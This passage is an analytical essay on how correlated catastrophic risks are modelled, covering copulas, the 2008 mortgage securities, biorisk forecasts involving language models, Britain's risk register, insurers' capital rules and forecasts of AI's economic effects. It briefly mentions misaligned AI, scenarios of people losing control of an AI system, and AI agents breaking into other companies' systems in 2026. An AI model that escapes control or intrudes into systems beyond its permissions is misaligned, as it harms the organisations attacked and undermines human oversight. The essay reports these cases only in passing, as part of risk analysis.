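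A Bayesian network needs fewer numbers because the analyst draws arrows only between events that directly affect one another. Each event has a conditional probability table, which gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The calm-or-turbulent example needs only 11 numbers, one for the chance of turbulence and two for each of the five catastrophes.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives a small network that connects harm to misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers didn't intend), insufficient testing and hostile attacks. If all three are direct causes of harm, the analyst must supply eight probabilities of harm, including one for misaligned AI that was well tested and not under attack. Touzet and colleagues like these networks because other people can inspect the assumptions, but they warn that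 the choice of causal arrows is a strong assumption that can be hard to check.

Engineers who study reactor safety often use a common-cause factor, β, which is the share of a component's failures that also disable its backups. If each of two emergency generators has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. If β is 10%, the chance is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.00108

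or about 11 times as high. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all of the plant's emergency diesel generators. Engineers can estimate β from the maintenance records of many plants, but nobody has similar records for civilisations.

A copula joins the probabilities of separate events into a probability for any combination of them, without modeling what causes what. In the common Gaussian version, each risk has a hidden score that follows a bell curve, and a 10% risk occurs when its score falls in the worst 10%. The analyst must supply the probability of each risk and the correlation between the scores. Two 10% risks have a 1% chance of both occurring if the correlation is zero, and a 3.2% chance if it is 0.5.

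Touzet and colleagues say that selecting the right copula can be difficult. The choice matters most for the rarest outcomes. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of about 0.36 gives any two of the five risks the same chance of both happening (2.4%) as the calm-or-turbulent model does. However, it puts the chance of all five happening together at 0.22%, compared with 0.09% in the calm-or-turbulent model. Because the two models agree on every pair of risks, even perfect data on pairs couldn't show which model was right.

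Events can also depend on what happened earlier. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to steal passwords. Attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so a model that treats the next attempt as independent, with the same odds of success, will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds. A Markov chain can represent a sequence in which each step depends on the one before, but the analyst must estimate how the probability changes from step to step.

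### The mortgage securities of 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined large numbers of American mortgages into pools and sold claims on the pools in layers. Investors in the safest layer would lose money only if losses wiped out the layers below. Rating agencies gave many of these layers their highest grade.

Consider a pool of 100 mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, in which the safest layer loses money if more than 20 borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, that layer has about a 0.08% chance of losing money. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance of a housing slump, and that each borrower has a 34% chance of defaulting in a slump and a 4% chance otherwise. The average chance of default is still 10%, but the safest layer's chance of losing money rises to about 20%, roughly 250 times as high.

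Many analysts modelled the dependence between mortgage defaults with a Gaussian copula, and much of their data came from years when American house prices were rising and few borrowers defaulted together. When prices fell across the country, borrowers in many places defaulted at once. The analysts had misjudged the dependence, and they had also underestimated the risk of each loan because lenders had relaxed their standards.

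A plan for one catastrophe can fail if another happens at the same time. A country that relies on foreign help in a pandemic, for example, may not get it if the pandemic comes during a war.

### Forecasts of AI and epidemics

Because data on joint catastrophes are scarce, researchers have asked forecasters how one risk would change another. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how large language models (LLMs) would affect the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an LLM could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Several other hypothetical capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

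In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants made forecasts for 2028, assuming that LLMs had reached the capability by early 2026. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The experts thus believed the link between AI and epidemics depends heavily on policy.

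Most participants didn't expect an LLM to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched the virologists by April 2025. An expert who held both median views should therefore have raised their estimate to about 1.5%, unless the result changed their mind about what the test meant.

Later forecasts did not show such a rise. In August 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit, asked the institute to survey forecasters about a laboratory trial it was running. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the 77 superforecasters and experts again gave a median of 0.3% for 2028, although the definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The first study's 0.3% was the median for experts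 alone, so comparing the two doesn't directly test whether people changed their minds. But the comparison is a reason to doubt that experts would believe the risk was 1.5% once the condition was met.

In Active Site's trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About 5.2% of those with access to LLMs and the internet completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

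The forecasters also considered a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer LLMs. Their median forecast of outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of novices with LLMs succeeded and only 5% of the others did. They thus associated a fivefold increase in laboratory success with a little over twice the risk. That seems reasonable, since an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid getting caught. However, their median forecast for the LLM group's success rate was only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so they did not expect such a large effect soon.

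*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by lone individuals. In its model, certain AI capabilities raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1%. This almost sevenfold rise is similar to the fivefold rise in the first study, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for the model.

It is also unclear who should make such estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues that no direct formula from AI capabilities to risk is feasible, because the links are too complex. It asks experts to look at the hardest tasks an LLM can do, infer its broader abilities, and estimate how these would change each part of an attack. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), treats domain experts as the most valid source but says they are scarce, and leaves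 open whether superforecasters could do the same job. In the laboratory trial, the superforecasters' median forecasts of 8% without LLMs and 16% with them were closer to the results than the virologists' 30% and 40%. This is weak evidence, though, because it comes from one trial and only 17 virologists.

The 2022 tournament provides some indirect evidence that biological risks share a cause in scientific progress. Clancy reports that the superforecasters' median forecasts gave an engineered pathogen a 0.25% chance of killing over 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2030, and a 1.5% chance by 2050. That is about 0.03% a year until 2030 and 0.06% a year for the next two decades. For natural pathogens, the risk stays at about 0.06% a year. The forecasters evidently expected advances in biology to make attacks and accidents more dangerous but leave the natural risk about the same.

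### People who worry about everything

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people who expected more danger from AI also tended to expect more from pathogens and nuclear war. Perhaps pessimists and optimists disagree about something that affects every risk, such as how well governments cooperate. They may also differ in temperament or in how they use small probabilities. One reader of the institute's announcement suggested giving participants personality tests, on the theory that some people start from a general belief that the world is dangerous.

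Forecasts of two risks can be correlated even if the risks are independent. Suppose an optimist gives AI catastrophe and nuclear catastrophe a 1% chance each, and a pessimist gives them a 19% chance each. Both believe the risks are independent, so neither thinks a nuclear war would make an AI catastrophe more likely, but their forecasts of the two risks are perfectly correlated.

Their disagreement still matters to a reader who can't tell which of them is right. That reader should put each risk at 10% and the chance of both at 1.8%, the average of the optimist's 0.01% and the pessimist's 3.6%. Multiplying the two 10% figures gives only 1%. A nuclear catastrophe would be evidence that the pessimist was right, so the reader should then raise the chance of an AI catastrophe to 18%. The reader's uncertainty has the same mathematical effect as the turbulent world, even though nothing in the world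 connects the two dangers.

Researchers have to ask for conditional forecasts to find out whether forecasters think the risks themselves are connected. One Samotsvety forecaster gave such forecasts, with separate figures for worlds with and without superintelligence. If war and an AI calamity are independent within each world, those figures imply a 19.8% chance of both within ten years. Multiplying the overall probabilities of 39% and 40% gives 15.6%, so in this forecast superintelligence is a fairly weak common cause.

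### Can anyone estimate dependence from so few events?

Critics can object that all these numbers are guesses, because catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure how they depend on one another. If two catastrophes each happen in 10% of centuries, both will happen in the same century about once in 10,000 years if they are independent, and about once in 4,100 years in the calm-or-turbulent model. Written history isn't long enough to distinguish these rates, and nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century.

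Correlations between risks also depend on how the risks are categorised, so arbitrary categories produce arbitrary correlations. An analyst who splits "war" into "nuclear war" and "conventional war", for example, turns one risk into two strongly correlated ones. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) criticises the study of existential risk for using arbitrary categories and for neglecting other fields' work on risk assessment. It points to other ways of classifying risks, such as by the critical system under threat or by how the harm spreads. Researchers can study a shared weakness, such as reliance on a few countries for food, before a catastrophe exposes it.

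One reply is that an analyst can try a range of scenarios and see which conclusions hold in all of them. The table below keeps the chance of turbulence at 20% and the overall chance of each of the five catastrophes at 10%, and changes only how much turbulence matters.

| Each risk in a turbulent world | Each risk in a calm world | At least one | Two or more | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 8% | 0.001% |
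| 22% | 7% | 39% | 9% | 0.01% |
| 34% | 4% | 32% | 12% | 0.09% |
| 46% | 1% | 23% | 15% | 0.4% |

The chance of at least one catastrophe varies by less than a factor of two, while the chance of all five varies by a factor of about 400. A planner who wants to know whether any catastrophe is likely therefore needs only a rough idea of the dependence. One who is preparing for several at once needs a more precise estimate of it, and would learn more from studying what makes disasters coincide than from refining the five separate estimates.

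These ranges also depend on an invented 20% chance of turbulence and on the table's assumption that the 10% for each catastrophe is correct. Clancy instead asks how large a risk would have to be to change a decision. He estimates that the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers if those dangers add less than about 0.15% to annual mortality and can't end civilisation. The tournament's forecasts were well below that level, so he doesn't need a precise estimate for this question.

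The answer is much less clear when the end of civilisation is included. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' figures would justify not speeding up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. The superforecasters' figures would justify this only if the future were worth vastly more.

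## How do governments and insurers compare unlike risks?

Governments must decide how many vaccines to stockpile, and insurers must decide how much money to hold in reserve, even though nobody can measure how one catastrophe changes the chance of another. They rarely try to calculate a total probability of disaster. The British government sorts risks into bands, the World Economic Forum ranks them by survey, and insurers follow rules for converting them into sums of money.

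### A national risk register

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The latest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July 2026. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

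The responsible department first writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding very unlikely extremes. This keeps officials from comparing the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). In the 2026 pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill from an unknown pathogen.

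The department then estimates the chance that this scenario happens at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism, the period is two years, because attackers change their methods quickly. To estimate these risks, assessors weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets. Each estimate falls into one of five bands. The pandemic is in the 5–25% band, which scores 4.

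Departments also score the harm from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services and economic damage, and combine the seven scores into one impact score. The table shows the likelihood bands with some of the example impact thresholds from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
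| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The pandemic scores 5 for impact, the top band. On the 2026 matrix, which plots likelihood against impact, it shares a cell with a failure of the water supply. The top band has no upper limit, so two disasters in that cell can differ greatly in size. If half of Britain fell ill and one patient in a hundred died, the pandemic would kill about 350,000 people, 350 times the number needed for a 5.

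Readers can't use the matrix to calculate the chance of at least one disaster. For five independent risks in the 5–25% band, that chance could be anywhere from 23% to 76%. Many of the risks also overlap. For example, a cyberattack on a water company could cause a loss of drinking water, which is listed separately. The scenarios are only samples, so a milder pandemic that still killed thousands might not count. Readers can't add up the impact scores either, because each step up the scale represents roughly five times as many deaths or ten times the cost.

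The two time periods also make likelihoods harder to compare. At a steady hazard rate, a 5–25% chance over two years is a 12–51% chance over five. A terrorist attack and a flood in the same band may therefore have very different chances of happening by the same date, although the government says the scale allows like-for-like comparison.

Departments with very different evidence can all use the register. The health ministry has data on past epidemics and the security services have secret intelligence, and neither has to defend a figure more precise than a band. The government can then plan for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or power cuts, without knowing which disaster will cause them.

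### AI as a chronic risk

The government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a continuous, long-term problem like climate change, and assesses it separately instead of giving it its own cell on the matrix. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists 26 such risks. Departments must show how chronic risks make sudden emergencies worse. For instance, AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links AI to new entries in the register's 2026 edition for cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water systems and the police.

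The science and technology ministry runs yet another register, which covers scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. The public matrix therefore can't show whether ministers should worry more about such a scenario or a pandemic.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, argue that the classified assessment excludes the AI risks that are hardest to predict. They say it omits emerging risks more than two years away and any risk less likely than once in 100,000 years. The time limit probably matters more than the likelihood limit. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, which averages about 1 in 3,600 a year. Even their much lower forecast for 2030 averages about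 1 in 80,000 a year, just above the likelihood limit. But they expected nearly all the danger to come after 2030, so an assessment that looks only two years ahead would miss most of it.

The government has since promised to prepare better for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, who objected that the plans had no timetable and put no obligation on AI developers.

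### Criticism of risk matrices

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, a 2008 paper by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. He argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten, and that it can give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

Under the British bands, the smaller of two risks can score higher. Suppose one event has a 4.9% chance of killing 1,000 people, another has a 5.1% chance of killing 201, and deaths alone determine the impact score. Both score 4 for impact, but the second scores 4 for likelihood and the first only 3. The second therefore looks worse, although the first has nearly five times as many expected deaths (49 compared with about 10). Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the more severe risks are also the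 rarer ones. Most lists of disasters follow that pattern. Large floods, for example, are rarer than small ones.

Practitioners reply that a matrix is for planning and communication. The Cabinet Office calls the register a planning tool that is "not intended to be a prediction of future events". If two disasters both fill the hospitals, the government needs spare beds for either, and it doesn't much matter which one ranks higher. Lines around each risk's position in the full register show the uncertainty, and outside experts challenge the scores.

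That answer is good for planning hospital beds, but less convincing when officials use the ranking to divide a budget. The government's own guide says that standard scales let users "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". Planning for shared consequences can also fail if the scenario is too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped the register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms. The government now uses more varied scenarios to assess a risk's effects.

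Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with what the state must be able to do. They take many AI scenarios, from stolen models to engineered diseases, and assess which government powers and skills would help in each. In a pilot, they rated 13 of 65 capabilities themselves. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. But under a rule that counted only capabilities that would stop the crisis outright, mobilising institutions fell sharply and restricting an AI system's deployment ranked first.

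Counting every scenario equally avoids ranking AI scenarios by likelihood, but it is also a choice about weights. If the researchers had included twice as many disease scenarios, capabilities useful in an epidemic would have counted for more. They acknowledge this danger and note that 12 of 15 planning scenarios once used by the American emergency agency involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. Their remedy is to choose scenarios by fixed criteria, such as whether the harm is intended, so that readers can at least see where the weights come from.

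### The Global Risks Report

Between 12 August and 22 September 2025, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 people in business, government, universities and other organisations about 33 global risks for *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). It also surveyed 11,000 business leaders about the risks to their own countries.

For the coming year, respondents chose the one risk "most likely to present a material crisis on a global scale in 2026". They also estimated the severity of every risk over the next two and ten years, and the Forum ranked the risks by these scores.

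| Risk | Share choosing it for 2026 | Severity rank, two years | Severity rank, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 18% | 1 | Below 10 |
| State-based armed conflict | 14% | 5 | Below 10 |
| Economic downturn | 5% | 11 | Below 10 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 4% | 30 | 5 |

Geoeconomic confrontation means governments using tariffs, sanctions and other economic weapons against one another. State-based armed conflict includes civil wars and insurgencies as well as wars between countries. The 18% for confrontation is the share of respondents who chose it, and does not directly measure how likely a crisis is. Suppose every respondent gave confrontation a 30% chance of causing a global crisis in 2026, armed conflict a 29% chance, and everything else on the list a much lower one. Everyone would choose confrontation, so its share would be 100% and armed conflict's would be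 0%. The published shares would stay the same if every danger on the list became half as likely.

AI rises further between the two-year and ten-year rankings than any other risk. Its low position over two years could mean that respondents thought serious harm was unlikely by 2028, or that they expected the harm to be mild. Respondents rated each risk's "likely impact", which combines probability and severity. They also answered before AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026, so a new survey might rank AI higher.

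A risk's rank can also change when the danger itself hasn't, because one risk moves up whenever another falls below it. Economic downturn rose eight places in the two-year ranking at least partly because its own severity score rose, with the second-largest increase of any risk after geoeconomic confrontation.

The World Economic Forum maps the links between risks by asking respondents which other risks would follow if a particular risk arose, then connecting the risks they associate most strongly. Inequality was the most connected risk in 2026, closely followed by economic downturn. Downturn ranked only eleventh for severity over two years, so the severity ranking alone doesn't show how central respondents thought it was. Respondents also placed economic downturn and armed conflict among the five risks that geoeconomic confrontation would affect most.

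The links record what respondents believe about causes, so an analyst can't use them as correlations or conditional probabilities. A thick line between confrontation and war doesn't show whether a trade dispute raises the chance of war from 1% to 2% or from 10% to 50%.

Because the Forum doesn't use probabilities, it can include conditions such as inequality and pollution, which don't happen on a clear date. But nobody can later check whether the ranking was right. If there is no war by 2028, it won't mean that respondents were wrong to rank armed conflict fifth, because they never said how likely a war was.

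### Capital for an insurer's bad year

An insurer has to hold enough money to pay its claims in a very bad year. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, it needs enough to survive all but the worst one year in 200. The standard method first estimates how much the insurer could lose from each type of risk, such as falling share prices or property claims, in a year that bad. Simply adding those losses would assume that all the bad years coincide, so the rules combine them with a formula:

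C = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ × Lᵢ × Lⱼ)

Here C is the capital required, Lᵢ is the loss from one risk, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between two risks. The two Σ signs mean that the insurer adds up this product for every pair, including each risk paired with itself, for which the correlation is 1. With only two risks, the formula becomes

C = √(L₁² + L₂² + 2ρL₁L₂)

If each risk could cost the insurer £100 million, the squares add up to 20,000 and the last term is 20,000 times the correlation.

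| Correlation | Calculation | Capital needed (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √20,000 | 141 |
| 0.25 | √25,000 | 158 |
| 1 | √40,000 | 200 |

The insurer can hold £42 million less at a correlation of 0.25 than at 1, because the two risks are unlikely to have their worst years together. The standard rules set the correlation at 0.25 for several pairs of risks, including market losses and life insurance losses. They set it at zero for life insurance and property insurance, although a major war could cause heavy losses in both.

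The formula needs only one loss for each risk and one correlation for each pair, instead of the many joint probabilities that a full model requires. It is exact if the losses jointly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), because the spread of their sum then depends only on their separate spreads and correlations. But disasters usually cause no loss in a given year and occasionally cause an enormous one, so the formula can greatly overstate or understate the combined loss.

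Suppose each of two disasters has a 1% chance of costing an insurer £100 million in a year and otherwise costs nothing. With a correlation of 0.25, both happen in the same year about once in 390 years, so £100 million is enough to meet the one-in-200 standard and the formula's £158 million is too much. With a correlation of 0.5, both happen in the same year slightly more often than once in 200 years, so the insurer needs £200 million, but the formula gives £173 million.

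The formula can miss rarer disasters. If two disasters each have a 0.4% chance of happening in a year, neither is expected as often as once in 200 years, so the loss entered for each is zero and the formula requires no capital. But if the disasters are independent, the chance of at least one is 0.8%, and the insurer needs £100 million. Correlations estimated from ordinary years understate the risk further, as they did with mortgage securities before 2008.

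A global catastrophe is usually too unlikely to fall within the one-in-200 limit. The superforecasters' 9.05% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 averages about 0.12% a year, or roughly one year in 800. Solvency II has no separate category for AI, so losses from an AI failure would appear as liability claims, cyber claims or falling share prices. Governments can't exclude risks to their citizens, but insurers can refuse some risks, and ordinary property policies usually exclude war.

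### War, cyberattack and pandemic in money

The insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies compared 22 threats to 279 cities by their expected cost in *Lloyd's City Risk Index* (2018). For each threat, researchers estimated how often events of different sizes would occur and how much economic output each would destroy. They multiplied each loss by its yearly probability and added the results to get the expected loss per year. This was about $80 billion for war between states, $47 billion for a human pandemic and $37 billion for cyberattack.

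Expected losses can be added, unlike scores on a matrix. Correlation between the risks doesn't affect the sum as long as two disasters don't destroy the same output. Expected losses from all 22 threats came to about $547 billion a year, which a planner can compare with the cost of flood defences or vaccines.

The drawback of expected loss is that it can be the same for very different dangers. A 1% yearly chance of a war that costs $8 trillion and an 80% chance of storms that cost $100 billion both come to $80 billion a year. A country could pay for the storms out of its ordinary budget, but the war might ruin it. The index's figure for pandemics was about 0.1% of the cities' yearly output, whereas the world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020. The estimate could still be right, because it averages the losses from rare pandemics over many years without one.

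Measuring harm as lost output also gives little weight to the deaths of people who earn little or have retired. The method requires a probability for every threat, though it doesn't produce a single probability of disaster. AI wasn't one of the 22 threats. Samotsvety's forecasts of an AI calamity ranged from 1% to 40%, so an expected loss based on them could vary about fortyfold even if everyone agreed on the cost.

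## How are forecasts of AI progress tied to forecasts of economic shock and conflict?

Because advanced AI has no past record to extrapolate from, researchers describe several levels of AI progress and ask people how likely each one is and what would happen if AI reached it. The analyst then weights and adds the conditional forecasts, as in the earlier example of worlds with and without superintelligence. With three scenarios, S₁, S₂ and S₃, the chance of an event Y is

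P(Y) = P(S₁) × P(Y | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(Y | S₂) + P(S₃) × P(Y | S₃)

Suppose a forecaster gives slow progress a 50% chance, moderate progress 40% and rapid progress 10%, and puts the chance of a recession in 2030 under those three scenarios at 10%, 12% and 30%. The overall chance is then 12.8%. If the same person answers 25% when asked directly about a recession, at least one of the seven answers must be wrong.

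### A survey about the American economy

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used this method to ask how AI would change the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3% finished. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, calls the economists "leading", but only two came from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel prize winners. Respondents were also less experienced and less often cited than those invited. Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for experience and continent, which changed the results little.

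The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios don't cover how widely businesses use the technology, so a forecaster could expect very capable AI but slow adoption.

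Participants gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match for the world in 2030. This probability differs from the share of panelists who would choose the scenario, and confusion between the two had led to a revision of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. On average, the economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%. The superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6%, and the public gave it 18.1%.

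The table shows the economists' median forecasts. The growth figures are yearly averages for the five years before each date.

| Outcome | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output (GDP) | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth in total factor productivity | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
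| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Total factor productivity is output relative to the labour and capital used, so it rises when people find better ways of using both. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults working or looking for work. It can fall sharply without much change in unemployment, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2050 was 6% with rapid AI progress and 5% overall.

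Even the forecasts for rapid AI progress have precedents. American growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. With rapid progress, the median forecast for annual growth by 2050 was 5.3% among AI experts, 4.5% among the public and 4% among superforecasters. All three are far below the 30% annual growth that some writers on advanced AI have discussed.

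Economists gave several reasons for expecting so little change from such capable machines. The most common was that businesses took decades to get the full benefit of electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have stayed too close to the historical data shown prominently in the survey. The survey's date may also matter, since members of the LEAP panel surveyed in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability than this study's participants did, though their economic forecasts were much the same.

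### Checking that the answers agree

A reader can test the economists' forecasts for 2030 by weighting the medians for the three scenarios by 38.6%, 47.4% and 14%.

| Outcome in 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Weighted average | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| Workers' share of national income | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 54.1% | 54.3% |
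| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 12.6% | 10.1% |

The growth forecasts agree almost exactly. Checking this requires figures for the same year, 2030, and the better-known forecast of 3.5% growth with rapid AI progress is for 2050.

The forecasts of labour productivity agree less well. The economists' overall median forecast is 2.0%, the same as their median forecast for slow progress, although they thought moderate or rapid progress more likely than not. Some may have forgotten about AI when they gave their overall forecast. But the mismatch doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the medians may come from different people. Even one person's overall forecast has to equal the weighted average of their scenario forecasts only if the forecasts are probabilities or means. Their overall median only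 has to lie between their lowest and highest scenario medians.

Forecasts of extremes provide a stricter test. The chance of an extreme outcome overall can't be lower than the chance of reaching it through one scenario:

P(growth above x) ≥ P(rapid) × P(growth above x | rapid)

Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance and expects median growth of 4.5% if it happens. This implies at least a 10% chance of growth above 4.5%. But if their overall forecast is a bell curve centred on 2.5% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the chance of growth above 4.5% is only about 1 in 30,000. Their overall median looks sensible, but the spread around it is too narrow to be consistent with their forecast of rapid progress.

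Karger and colleagues applied a related test to every participant who gave a low, middle and high forecast. They fitted one curve to the person's overall forecast and another to the forecast for rapid progress, then calculated the variance, a measure of spread, that the forecast for slow or moderate progress would need to have. A person failed if this variance was negative, which is impossible. Between 11% and 21% of the economists failed, depending on the question. The public failed more often and the superforecasters less often. Some failures may result from the fitted curves, since people's real beliefs needn't follow a standard shape.

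### What a median leaves out

The median economist's forecast of 58.3% for labour force participation in 2050 implies a gradual decline from the current rate of 62%. A planner needs the whole range of forecasts to see how likely a much sharper shock is. The researchers combined the economists' individual probability curves for rapid progress and found about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050. At that level, about 46 million fewer people would be in the labour force than at the current rate, even if the adult population didn't grow.

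Multiplying this 14% by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about 2%. This is only the part of the risk that comes through rapid progress, and a government might reasonably prepare for it. Yet even someone who put the chance at 20% could give the same median of 58.3%.

The method of pooling also affects the extremes. The economists estimated the annual growth rate that had only a 10% chance of being exceeded by 2030 with rapid progress. Their median estimate was 5.5%. The combined curve gives 6.4% because it also reflects how far the economists disagree with one another. Karger and colleagues use the medians for their main results and cite evidence that they may be more accurate, but the combined curve is better for finding out what any of the experts fear.

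Rapid AI progress widens the range of forecasts mostly towards higher output and fewer jobs. The median economist gave a 10% chance that growth by 2030 would be below 1.0% a year overall, and below 1.2% a year if progress is rapid. Some economists thought that mass departures from work, unrest or war could reduce output if progress is rapid, but as a group they saw little extra danger to growth.

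### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters agree about the economics of AI and disagree mainly about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the economists' combined forecast into four parts. For growth by 2030, 78.7% of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario, and 4.9% from their uncertainty about which scenario would happen. Disagreement about growth within a scenario contributed 16.1%, and disagreement about the likely pace of AI only 0.3%.

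The result counts against Cunningham's view, at least for these economists, but the test has weaknesses. Two people may both assume "rapid progress" but imagine different AI systems, so some disagreement about AI could be counted as disagreement about economics. The researchers also had to merge slow and moderate progress, so the calculation misses disagreement about which is more likely. This probably matters little for growth by 2030, because the medians for slow and moderate progress are only 0.6 points apart.

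Few people with extreme views about AI took part in the survey. If more had, disagreement about the pace of AI progress would probably have mattered more.

### Cybercrime and democracy

In the ninth wave of the LEAP panel, the Forecasting Research Institute applied similar scenarios to narrower harms. It asked how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI had doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025.

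| AI progress by 2030 | Losses in 2026 | Losses in 2028 | Losses in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The median expert expected losses in 2031 to be 52% higher with rapid AI progress. In that case, the experts also saw a one in four chance of losses of at least $93 billion that year. Many forecasters thought convincing fake voices and videos and personalised messages would make fraud easier, while old computer systems and human habits would remain hard to fix.

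Even the median forecast for rapid AI progress implies that losses will grow more slowly than they have recently. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, and reaching the forecast $70 billion in 2031 would take growth of about 22% a year. The $24 billion gap between the scenarios is less than 0.1% of American output. Extra losses of that size would be serious for the victims, but too small to be an economic shock unless attacks also stopped banks or power companies from working.

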